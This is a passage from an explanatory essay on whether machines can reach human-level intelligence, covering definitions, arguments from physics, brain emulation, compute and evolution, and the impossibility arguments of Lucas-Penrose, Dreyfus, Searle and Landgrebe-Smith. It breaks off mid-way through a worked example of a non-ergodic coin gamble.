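# Whether machines can reach human-level intelligence, and how much one researcher's idea can speed it up

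## What is the question, and what is the argument from individual ideas?

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do the full range of human intellectual tasks about as well as people do. Companies and newspapers mostly use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for roughly the same thing. The aim is old. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, wrote *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of answers for laymen that he first deposited in 1998. He described the field's ultimate effort as making programs that can "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans", though he added that many researchers were much less ambitious.

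Disputes about such machines often run together three questions that need separate answers:

- Is human-level machine intelligence possible in principle? That is, does any law of physics, mathematics or logic rule it out, whatever the cost or date?
- How probable is it that anyone will build it?
- When will that happen?

Even if such a machine is possible, the chance that somebody builds one could be anything from near zero to near certainty, because it also depends on money, politics and interest. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, told Time magazine in 1956 that he did not think anybody would ever put up enough money for space travel. His forecast about funding was wrong, but someone with complete confidence in the physics of rockets could have made it. According to the talk summary in Deutsch and Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the physicist David Deutsch holds that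 AGI will certainly come, that it is very hard to make, and that nothing suggests it is close.

### Some vocabulary

An algorithm is a series of exact steps that a computer can follow without judgement. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to do a job.

Most current AI consists of neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes a number on to other units. The computer sets these weights itself through training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a big neural network that learns from text. Musser explains in *AI labs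 are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that its basic training task is to predict the next word in a passage. If the network gives "mat" a 10% chance after "the cat sat on the", and the next word in the text is "mat", training raises that chance slightly.

A laboratory can get a better model by using more compute with its current algorithm or by finding a better algorithm, which takes ideas. How much any single idea matters depends a good deal on how far extra compute can replace it.

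### What counts as human-level

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, refers in its founding charter to systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so on a literal reading the machine may have to do physical work. If "most" means more than half of the value, office work alone might be enough, and a program without a body would qualify.

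Müller and Bostrom used a different measure in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of experts published in 2016 that reappeared online in 2025. They asked about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it tends to provoke resistance, but one expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The distinction matters because many professions are rare, while a large share of workers sell things, drive, farm or look after people, so a machine could easily meet one standard and not the other.

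A third approach, from 2025, is based on cognitive abilities rather than jobs. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human cognition, to divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. This leaves out manual work. Another weakness, which McCarthy had described long before, is that a test can be informative about children but much less so about computers. Children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well at other intellectual tasks, but even a very limited computer can repeat digits.

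All of these definitions are based on performance, which Deutsch thinks misses the point. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he argues that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software, because human thinking mainly consists of choosing one's motivations. McCarthy, by contrast, thought that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for human in conversation with a knowledgeable observer. He thought a machine that failed might still be intelligent, since it might just not know enough about people to imitate one.

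Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. People thinking of different dimensions can disagree about whether the same system counts as AGI, as they did when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026. Definitions can also become less demanding. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained of researchers who redefined the goal so that people kept part of the task that the program should have done.

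Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, states these complaints mathematically. He writes the claim that a system A is an AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π measures success, and B is a budget of resources such as compute, memory and time. Generality is then the average of Π over tasks drawn according to μ, within the budget. For example, a hypothetical system might score 0.9 on short desk tasks and 0.5 on tasks that require months of learning on the job. Its average is 0.82 if desk tasks make up 80% of the mix, but 0.62 if they make up 30%. With a pass mark of 0.75, it would count as an AGI only under the first mix.

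Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. He is probably right, but the term is still usable. "Taller than a typical adult" is also a sociological comparison, and people can settle most cases of it. Still, without a theoretical definition, forecasters may have different tasks in mind, so two forecasts with different dates may not disagree.

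### The argument from individual ideas

One popular reason for optimism comes from history and is older than computers. In a 1936 book on rockets, Philip Cleator, the first president of the British Interplanetary Society, reminded readers that heavier-than-air flight had once seemed impossible too. Woolley noted this appeal in his review for Nature but still dismissed space rockets as "essentially impracticable"; David Darling's entry *Cleator, P(hilip) E(llaby) (1908–1994)* reproduces the passage. The Spectator's *Going Up* (1957) mocked Woolley, by then Astronomer Royal, and compared him to Simon Newcomb, the American astronomer who had denied the possibility of flight just before the Wright brothers took off. A forum post titled *Is AGI even possible?* now makes the same comparison for AI.

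Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Experts called powered flight and space travel impossible.
2. Individuals then had ideas that made them possible.
3. Human-level machine intelligence may lack only an idea of that kind.
4. So it is possible, and perhaps probable.
5. One researcher who finds the idea might bring it much closer.

The experts' mistakes show that a distinguished scientist's confident denial is weak evidence that something is impossible, but they don't show that it is possible. Newcomb was wrong about the aeroplane, but he was right to object, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference. He pointed out that mathematicians tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, and eventually proved that the problem has no solution. He also cited an expedition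 to Texas, paid for by Congress, to bring down rain with dynamite. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd. Anyone who collects famous denials that failed ought to count the ones that held up as well, but hardly anybody does.

Newcomb and Woolley made claims about what was practicable, not about what the laws of nature forbid. The Spectator reported that Newcomb called flight contrary to the laws of physics, but his claim in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* was only that no combination of *known* substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine to carry people long distances through the air. He allowed that there might be a flying machine with a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some unsuspected form of force. Woolley's word was "impracticable". Their errors are therefore weak evidence about what is possible in principle,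 and better evidence of how badly experts can judge how likely other people are to build something.

The claim about probability depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to misread. "May lack only an idea" means that, for all anyone knows, one idea would be enough. That ignorance cannot establish whether the machine is possible in principle, which is a fact about physics and logic. To show that the machine is probable, someone would also have to show that few things are missing and that people are likely to find them.

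The claims about individuals concern the speed of progress. They hold only if the Wright brothers, and John Houbolt, the NASA engineer who pressed for Apollo's method of landing, had ideas that nobody else would have had soon afterwards. The same would have to be true of the researcher in premise 5. Not everyone finds this plausible for AI. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, another forum post, expresses puzzlement that anyone would expect a small organisation to beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI.

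### McCarthy on missing ideas

The argument's strongest support comes from McCarthy, who reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, "and therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved". He noted that a few people expected to reach it by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. He himself thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If he is right, only ideas are missing, as the argument requires. But if the date cannot be predicted, there is also no firm way to estimate how many years a new idea would save.

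Others have since said much the same. In a press article quoted by Slashdot in May 2025, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, and other sceptics held that human-level intelligence needs at least one big idea nobody has yet had, and that no one can know how long that will take. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares the problem to reaching the Moon. Two hundred years ago, he writes, no one could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would get there, and we know as little now about the technology of human-level intelligence. He is nevertheless sure that we will not "fly there on winged aircraft". If the aircraft stand for present methods, this seems at odds with the rest of his argument, because someone who does not know what the technology will look like is badly placed to say what it won't be.

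"Cannot be predicted" is too strong if it means that nobody can estimate the odds. Physicists cannot say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they can give the chance that it will decay within a year. No such law governs when a missing idea will be found, so any estimate is much less reliable, but people can still make one. Some of McCarthy's evidence is also out of date. He wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading, and that Go programs were very bad players. Large language models now learn mostly by reading, and programs beat people at Go.

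### How an idea saves time

Ideas can matter in two ways. Without an enabling idea, nobody can reach the goal at any affordable cost. An efficiency gain saves time or money by getting the same result from fewer resources, but it is not indispensable. Newcomb drew a similar distinction when he contrasted "mere ingenious contrivances" with the discovery of an agency that earlier workers had never conceived of. He wrote in October 1903, in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, that flight "must await progress of a different kind from that of invention".

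The games that McCarthy discussed show how the line between an enabling idea and an efficiency gain can move. Human players break a position into parts and analyse those parts separately before combining them. Chess programs lacked this mechanism and made up for it with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion. In chess, the missing idea would have been an efficiency gain, because compute could replace it. In Go, considerable effort had not produced a program that played well by 2007, and the missing idea looked like an enabling one. As computers get cheaper, researchers can afford more computation, so an idea that is enabling in one decade can become an efficiency gain in the next.

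The time saved by an efficiency gain is simple to calculate. Suppose a human-level system needs eight times the compute that any laboratory can now afford, and affordable compute doubles every year. Laboratories would be able to afford the system in three years. A method that halves the compute required would get them there in two, saving a year.

For a person, the right measure is counterfactual acceleration: the date at which something would have happened without that person or idea, minus the date at which it happens with them. With invented dates:

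- Without researcher A, somebody else has the idea in 2033 and the machine works in 2043.
- With A, the idea comes in 2030 and the machine works in 2040, so the acceleration is 2043 − 2040 = 3 years.

Even if the idea is indispensable, A may be worth only three years because someone else was already on the way to finding it. A could also be worth nothing. If the chips that the machine needs won't exist until 2043 in either case, the idea will go unused for thirteen years and the machine will arrive no sooner. In McCarthy's view, the hardware has been good enough for decades, so having the idea a year earlier means having the machine a year earlier.

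## Why might a machine be able to match human intelligence at all?

A researcher's idea can speed up the arrival of human-level machine intelligence only if such intelligence is possible. Most arguments that it is possible start from the brain, the only object that already has human-level intelligence, though the oldest argument starts from the computer.

### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before anyone had built one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to tell which is the woman, while the man tries to pass for her. A machine then takes the man's part, and it does well if the interrogator guesses wrong as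 often as before.

Typing the answers separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine "for its inability to shine in beauty competitions". In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer comes after thirty seconds and is 100 too low. A machine pretending to be a person might answer this way.

The game only defines success. Turing thought a computer could succeed because digital computers are universal. Some machines jump between a finite number of definite states, and a table can list which state follows from each state and input. A digital computer can use that table to work out what the machine will do next. With enough memory and speed, and the right program, one computer can therefore mimic any machine of this kind. The remaining question is whether a program exists that would succeed at the game,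 and Turing asked it about "imaginable computers", not the ones in his laboratory.

But a person may not be a machine of this kind. Turing conceded that strictly speaking nothing is, because everything moves continuously. We can ignore the positions between on and off in a light switch, but the in-between states of a nervous system might matter. He conjectured that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Passing that test is much easier than doing the full range of human intellectual tasks, since a program could keep up five minutes of conversation and still be useless at a job that takes a month.

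### The argument from physics

The worry about continuous systems goes away if computers can imitate those too:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. So a computer could simulate a brain closely enough to do the intellectual tasks that a brain does.

People often cite the Church-Turing thesis to support the claim about simulation. Alonzo Church, an American logician, and Turing each arrived at a version of it in 1936. It holds that a simple idealised computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, given unlimited time and paper. It doesn't cover physical systems such as storms or livers, and it covers brains only if they work by following rules, which is part of the dispute.

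In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed as a physical principle that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. His universal computer is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can simulate it to any desired accuracy, but the time required generally grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Deutsch's principle supplies the missing step, but it is a claim about the laws of nature and is only as secure as present physics. This is the easiest step in the argument to dispute, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do, arguing that no mathematics can model a system as complex as the brain.

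Another worry is that small errors in a simulation grow. In Turing's example, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A simulated brain would soon behave differently from the brain it copied. The aim is a system that performs as well as a person, so this hardly matters. Such a system need not predict what one particular person will do, just as a simulated storm can be realistic without matching a real one.

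A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't limit how long the simulation takes. If a brain simulated molecule by molecule needed longer than the age of the universe to answer one question, the conclusion would still be true but would have no practical use.

### Chalmers on copying a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to get from possibility to a forecast. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out what he called the emulation argument:

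1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every organ besides the brain appears to be one. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Things that might prevent it include a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

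The emulation argument is stronger than the one from physics in one respect, because the emulation need not run on a digital computer. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build devices that use the same processes. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, much as Turing did, and so sets aside the question of whether an emulation would really understand anything. This approach suits a definition of human-level intelligence based on tasks.

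Someone could still argue that the brain is not a machine because something non-physical affects it in ways that nobody could emulate. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. He does not consider the question entirely settled.

The claim that people will have the capacity is weaker. He supports it partly by saying that physical processes can be simulated arbitrarily closely, but that shows only what would be possible with unlimited resources. He also argues that biology keeps advancing and shows no sign of a limit. The best test of that argument is the state of biology itself.

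### What brain emulation has achieved

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a user asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

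An emulation needs both a connectome (a map of the connections between neurons) and recordings of the living brain's activity. The table shows the state of this work for five species, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About 50% | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body and surroundings |
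| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands | Neural responses and circuit functions in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | About 80% | Activity in a circuit that controls the eyes; responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
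| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in hospital patients | Nothing comparable; human-scale runs test the hardware, with simplified neurons |

In the human sample, people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 cells. Still, the cost of mapping is falling fast. Mapping each neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original roundworm map, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than zebrafish neurons.

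Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading a further $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall from billions of dollars to perhaps half a billion.

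More money won't solve every problem, though. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect but very little about the molecules that determine how strongly a connection acts or how readily a neuron fires. Modellers have to work out these properties from recordings of neural activity, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even at speeds too slow to catch individual signals. Physical constraints may prevent such recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers also don't know how much detail a model needs. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and these may be essential.

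The plan is therefore to study worms, flies and fish to find the rule by which a neuron's structure determines what it does, and then to apply that rule to a mammal's wiring map. Nobody has found the rule yet, so emulation seems to need an enabling idea of its own, even though it can look like a way to build intelligence without understanding it.

One person might also make a large difference in brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and they think each one's presence or absence can shape the field's course. They hope to recruit, which gives them a reason to say this, but the claim is plausible for a field that small. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulating a human brain as a matter of when, and "likely a few decades away". The institute, which contributed a scientist to the 2025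 assessment, assumes in this forecast that somebody will find the missing rule in that time.

### How much computing power a brain needs

A machine doesn't have to copy a brain neuron by neuron to do what the brain does, and it may need much less computation than such a copy would. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts to estimate how much would be enough. He measures computation in FLOP/s, where one FLOP/s is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers per second.

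The method Carlsmith trusts most multiplies the number of signals passing through the brain's synapses each second by the computation needed to reproduce each one. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

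For comparison, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work. Together that makes:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ FLOP/s

The building has enough computing power for 100,000 brains on Carlsmith's central figure, and for 1,000 at the top of his main range. It would fall short of one brain only if a brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, in which case it would have a tenth of the computing power required.

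These are peak speeds, and a computer also has to store its data and move it fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can manage, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what the largest such chip holds. The work therefore has to be spread over many chips, and the connections between them become the bottleneck.

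Training a system takes far more computation than running it once it is finished. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. So a data centre might not be able to train an artificial mind even if it could run 100,000 of them.

Even so, computing speed no longer looks like the main obstacle, unless matching the brain takes far more of it than Carlsmith thinks likely. Chalmers judged in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. McCarthy went further and claimed that much older and slower computers were fast enough. Carlsmith's figures do not refute this, because they estimate how much computing power would probably be enough, and a more efficient method than the brain's might need less.

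### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people probably can too, before long. Engineers should be faster than evolution, which works without foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier made a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it. This is a better use of the history of flight than a list of astronomers' mistakes about it, because birds prove that something heavier than air can fly.

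But the fact that intelligence evolved once does not show that it evolves easily. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. We would therefore observe our own existence either way, so it is little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Surveying only lottery winners would likewise give little evidence of the odds of winning.

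How much this objection weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Someone who first thought easy and hard evolution equally likely would then consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard. This rescues the argument, but it uses almost no evidence. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance of a world with infinitely many observers like us, we must be certain that we live in it, so it seems unwise to rely on the assumption much.

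The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers of some kind. The selection effect then applies fully, but only to the steps that led to us. Observers will always find that whatever their intelligence required evolved at least once among their ancestors, but not necessarily that it evolved twice.

Shulman and Bostrom look at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If getting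 from a primitive nervous system to this level were extremely improbable, it would be surprising for it to have happened several times on one planet.

They acknowledge gaps in this reply. An octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as chess programs beat people but can do little else. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so the stroke of luck could have come before their lineages split. And no other species has reached the human level. That may be because the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so, but it still leaves no evidence from other species about the final step to human-level intelligence.

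Timing gives some evidence about that stretch. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick several locks, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. For those burglars, even a lock that takes a million years on average opened within the hour, so we can learn almost nothing about its difficulty from how long it took. But the time left over at the end tends to be about as long as the gaps between hard locks. Earth has been habitable for billions of years and has perhaps one billion left, which suggests only a handful of very improbable steps in the whole history of life. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. On this model, there was very probably at most one such step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. So timing is evidence against extreme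 difficulty after the first nervous systems, but we can learn much less from it about what came before.

Granting that evolution had no extraordinary luck, engineers still have to match it. One way is to repeat the process on computers, with programs that vary, compete and reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom start from about 10²⁴ neurons in the world's insects and allow ten times that for all animals together, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running everything a billion times faster:

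10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

Colossus, as it opened, would have needed 10¹⁷ times more computing power to simulate the evolution of nervous systems in a year. With other neuron models, Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power required range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. Engineers could greatly reduce the requirement by selecting for intelligence alone, which evolution never did, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

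If the brain is a physical mechanism, as the evidence suggests, there is no known barrier in principle to a machine that matches it. These arguments give much weaker support to the claim that anyone will build one. Nobody has found the rule needed to copy a brain, and repeating evolution by brute force would take more computing power than anyone can afford. A method that needs less computing may well exist, since nothing pushed evolution to search efficiently, but people may not find it.

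## Do the arguments that it is impossible succeed?

Several philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists argue that there is a barrier to human-level machine intelligence, but they disagree about what it makes impossible. Some argue that no machine could ever do what people do. John Searle's argument is only about whether a machine would understand what it was doing. According to a mathematical argument from 2024, nobody could train a human-level machine, even though one could exist.

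### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms with fixed rules for deriving other statements from them, and it is consistent if the rules never lead to a contradiction. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about numbers. For any such system, he found a way to write a statement about numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". The system can't prove that statement because it is consistent, so the statement is true.

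The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and Roger Penrose, in 1989, used this theorem against the idea of a thinking machine:

1. A computer program that proves mathematical statements is equivalent to a formal system.
2. If the program is consistent, there is a true statement that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So no program can do everything that a human mathematician does.

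Penrose's belief that the brain relies on processes beyond any algorithm comes from this argument.

The problem is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a program can work that out too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a simple system, but here the system is a program that captures everything the mathematician can prove, so the mathematician would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes this as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose, and traces objections of this sort back to Turing.

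Good mathematicians have wrongly believed that their own reasoning was consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be basic laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that these laws led to a contradiction. If people reason inconsistently, Gödel's theorem does not limit them or a machine that reasons as they do. If they are consistent but cannot show it, they may have unprovable truths of their own, in which case they have no advantage over the machine.

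Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a related but more modest theorem, that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if its users assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, the system judges whether computer programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program G that queries the system about whether G itself stops. G runs forever if the system answers that G stops, and stops at once if the system gives any other reply. An accurate system can never answer that G stops, because G would then run forever. G therefore stops, and users who trust the system can prove it.

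The users' advantage comes entirely from their trust in the system, and the same argument applies to people. Suppose Ann is a mathematician who never makes a false claim, and someone writes a program that runs forever if Ann declares that it stops, and otherwise stops at once. Colleagues who trust Ann can prove that the program stops, but Ann can never correctly say so. By this definition, Ann does not reason at human level either. The theorem is a reason not to expect a machine that is both infallible and able to match every person on every problem, but it is no obstacle to a machine that makes mistakes, as people do.

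### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more practical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when AI researchers mostly tried to give programs facts and rules:

1. A computer can do only what somebody can spell out for it as explicit rules.
2. Much of human intelligence is know-how that nobody can spell out, such as keeping one's balance on a bicycle or noticing that a friend is upset.
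3. So a computer cannot have human intelligence.

Writing more rules doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must also know when each rule applies. "Don't interrupt people" is a good rule, but not when the building is on fire. A programmer can add that exception, but there will always be another, and people handle exceptions without a list of them.

According to Holistic News' *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know*, the computer scientist Peter Denning uses his book *Turing's Mistake* to reject two claims that have shaped AI research: that software can recreate intelligence without a body, and that a machine thinks if it can pass for a person in conversation. He argues that both leave out tacit knowledge, the large part of human understanding that people cannot easily put into words or into a form computers can process.

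Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, but a computer does not need explicit rules for a task if it can learn from examples. Nobody can write down what makes a photograph a picture of a leopard, but in 2012 a neural network learned to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, far better than earlier programs had. Its programmers wrote rules for adjusting the network's weights, but none for recognising leopards. The know-how is stored in the weights, which a computer can process even though no person can read them as rules.

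People also acquire most of their know-how by practice. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes humans as transforming their minds through extensive training from childhood into adulthood, and proposes today's AI as a model of how people learn. It also acknowledges that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways that people do not.

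The objection is harder to dismiss when it is aimed at learning itself. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and that nobody could supply the data to train a machine in it. They have a point about text, since a nurse's notes don't record how a vein feels under the fingertip. But sensors can record pressure, and a machine with a body can generate its own data by trying things and observing the results, as the nurse did. Whether this would take a feasible amount of trial and error is an open question, though it matters less if "human-level" covers only intellectual tasks.

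### Symbols without understanding

In a thought experiment that Searle, an American philosopher, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out other characters as the book directs, and passes them back. The book is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle's argument is:

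1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. The man does everything that such a program does, and he understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that the man is just one part, and that the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years.

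Answering the question about human-level intelligence doesn't require settling that dispute, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A machine could meet a performance-based definition of human-level intelligence without understanding anything. Searle also accepted that some machines can think. He called our bodies and brains machines, as Rapaport (2023) notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*.

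The linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller applied a related idea to language models in 2020. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. They argue that a system that learns only from form has no way to learn meaning.

In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts impersonating one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and has nothing useful to send.

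Bender and Koller therefore predict a failure of performance, which Searle does not. But how often a system fails in this way depends on what its text covers. The octopus has only two people's messages, whereas a language model can combine many accounts of bears, sticks and weapons. Developers also train models on images, and an argument about learning from form alone would need further support to apply to those models.

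Present systems seem to be missing something. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that have outperformed people on advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at primary-school problems, or answer a question correctly in one wording and struggle with it in another. A lack of understanding might explain this. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, concludes that current neural networks cannot produce human-level intelligence at any scale, because their structure is insufficient for genuine understanding. That conclusion follows only if some human task is impossible without whatever the networks lack.

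Even with that premise, the argument would apply to only one kind of machine. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, agreed in 2023 that language models didn't really understand language. He thought they only appeared to have abilities such as revising beliefs and making plans. But he pointed out that nobody has shown that a computer could not have these abilities, and older programs built on explicit logic already had some of them. So Searle and Bender may be right about understanding and still not have found a limit on what machines can do.

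### Complex systems and the limits of mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument does concern performance. They first made it in a book in 2022 and restated it in October 2026:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically, so data from their past do not reliably show what they will do next.
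3. A computer can only run mathematical models, and no mathematical model can capture such a system adequately.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

They call a system complex when it evolves, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium, and has parts whose interactions keep changing what the system can do.

A process is ergodic if the average for one case over a long time equals the average over many cases at one moment. Dice are like this: a thousand rolls of one die and one roll each of a thousand dice both average about 3.5. To illustrate a process that isn't, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over many players grows by 5% a round:

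½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

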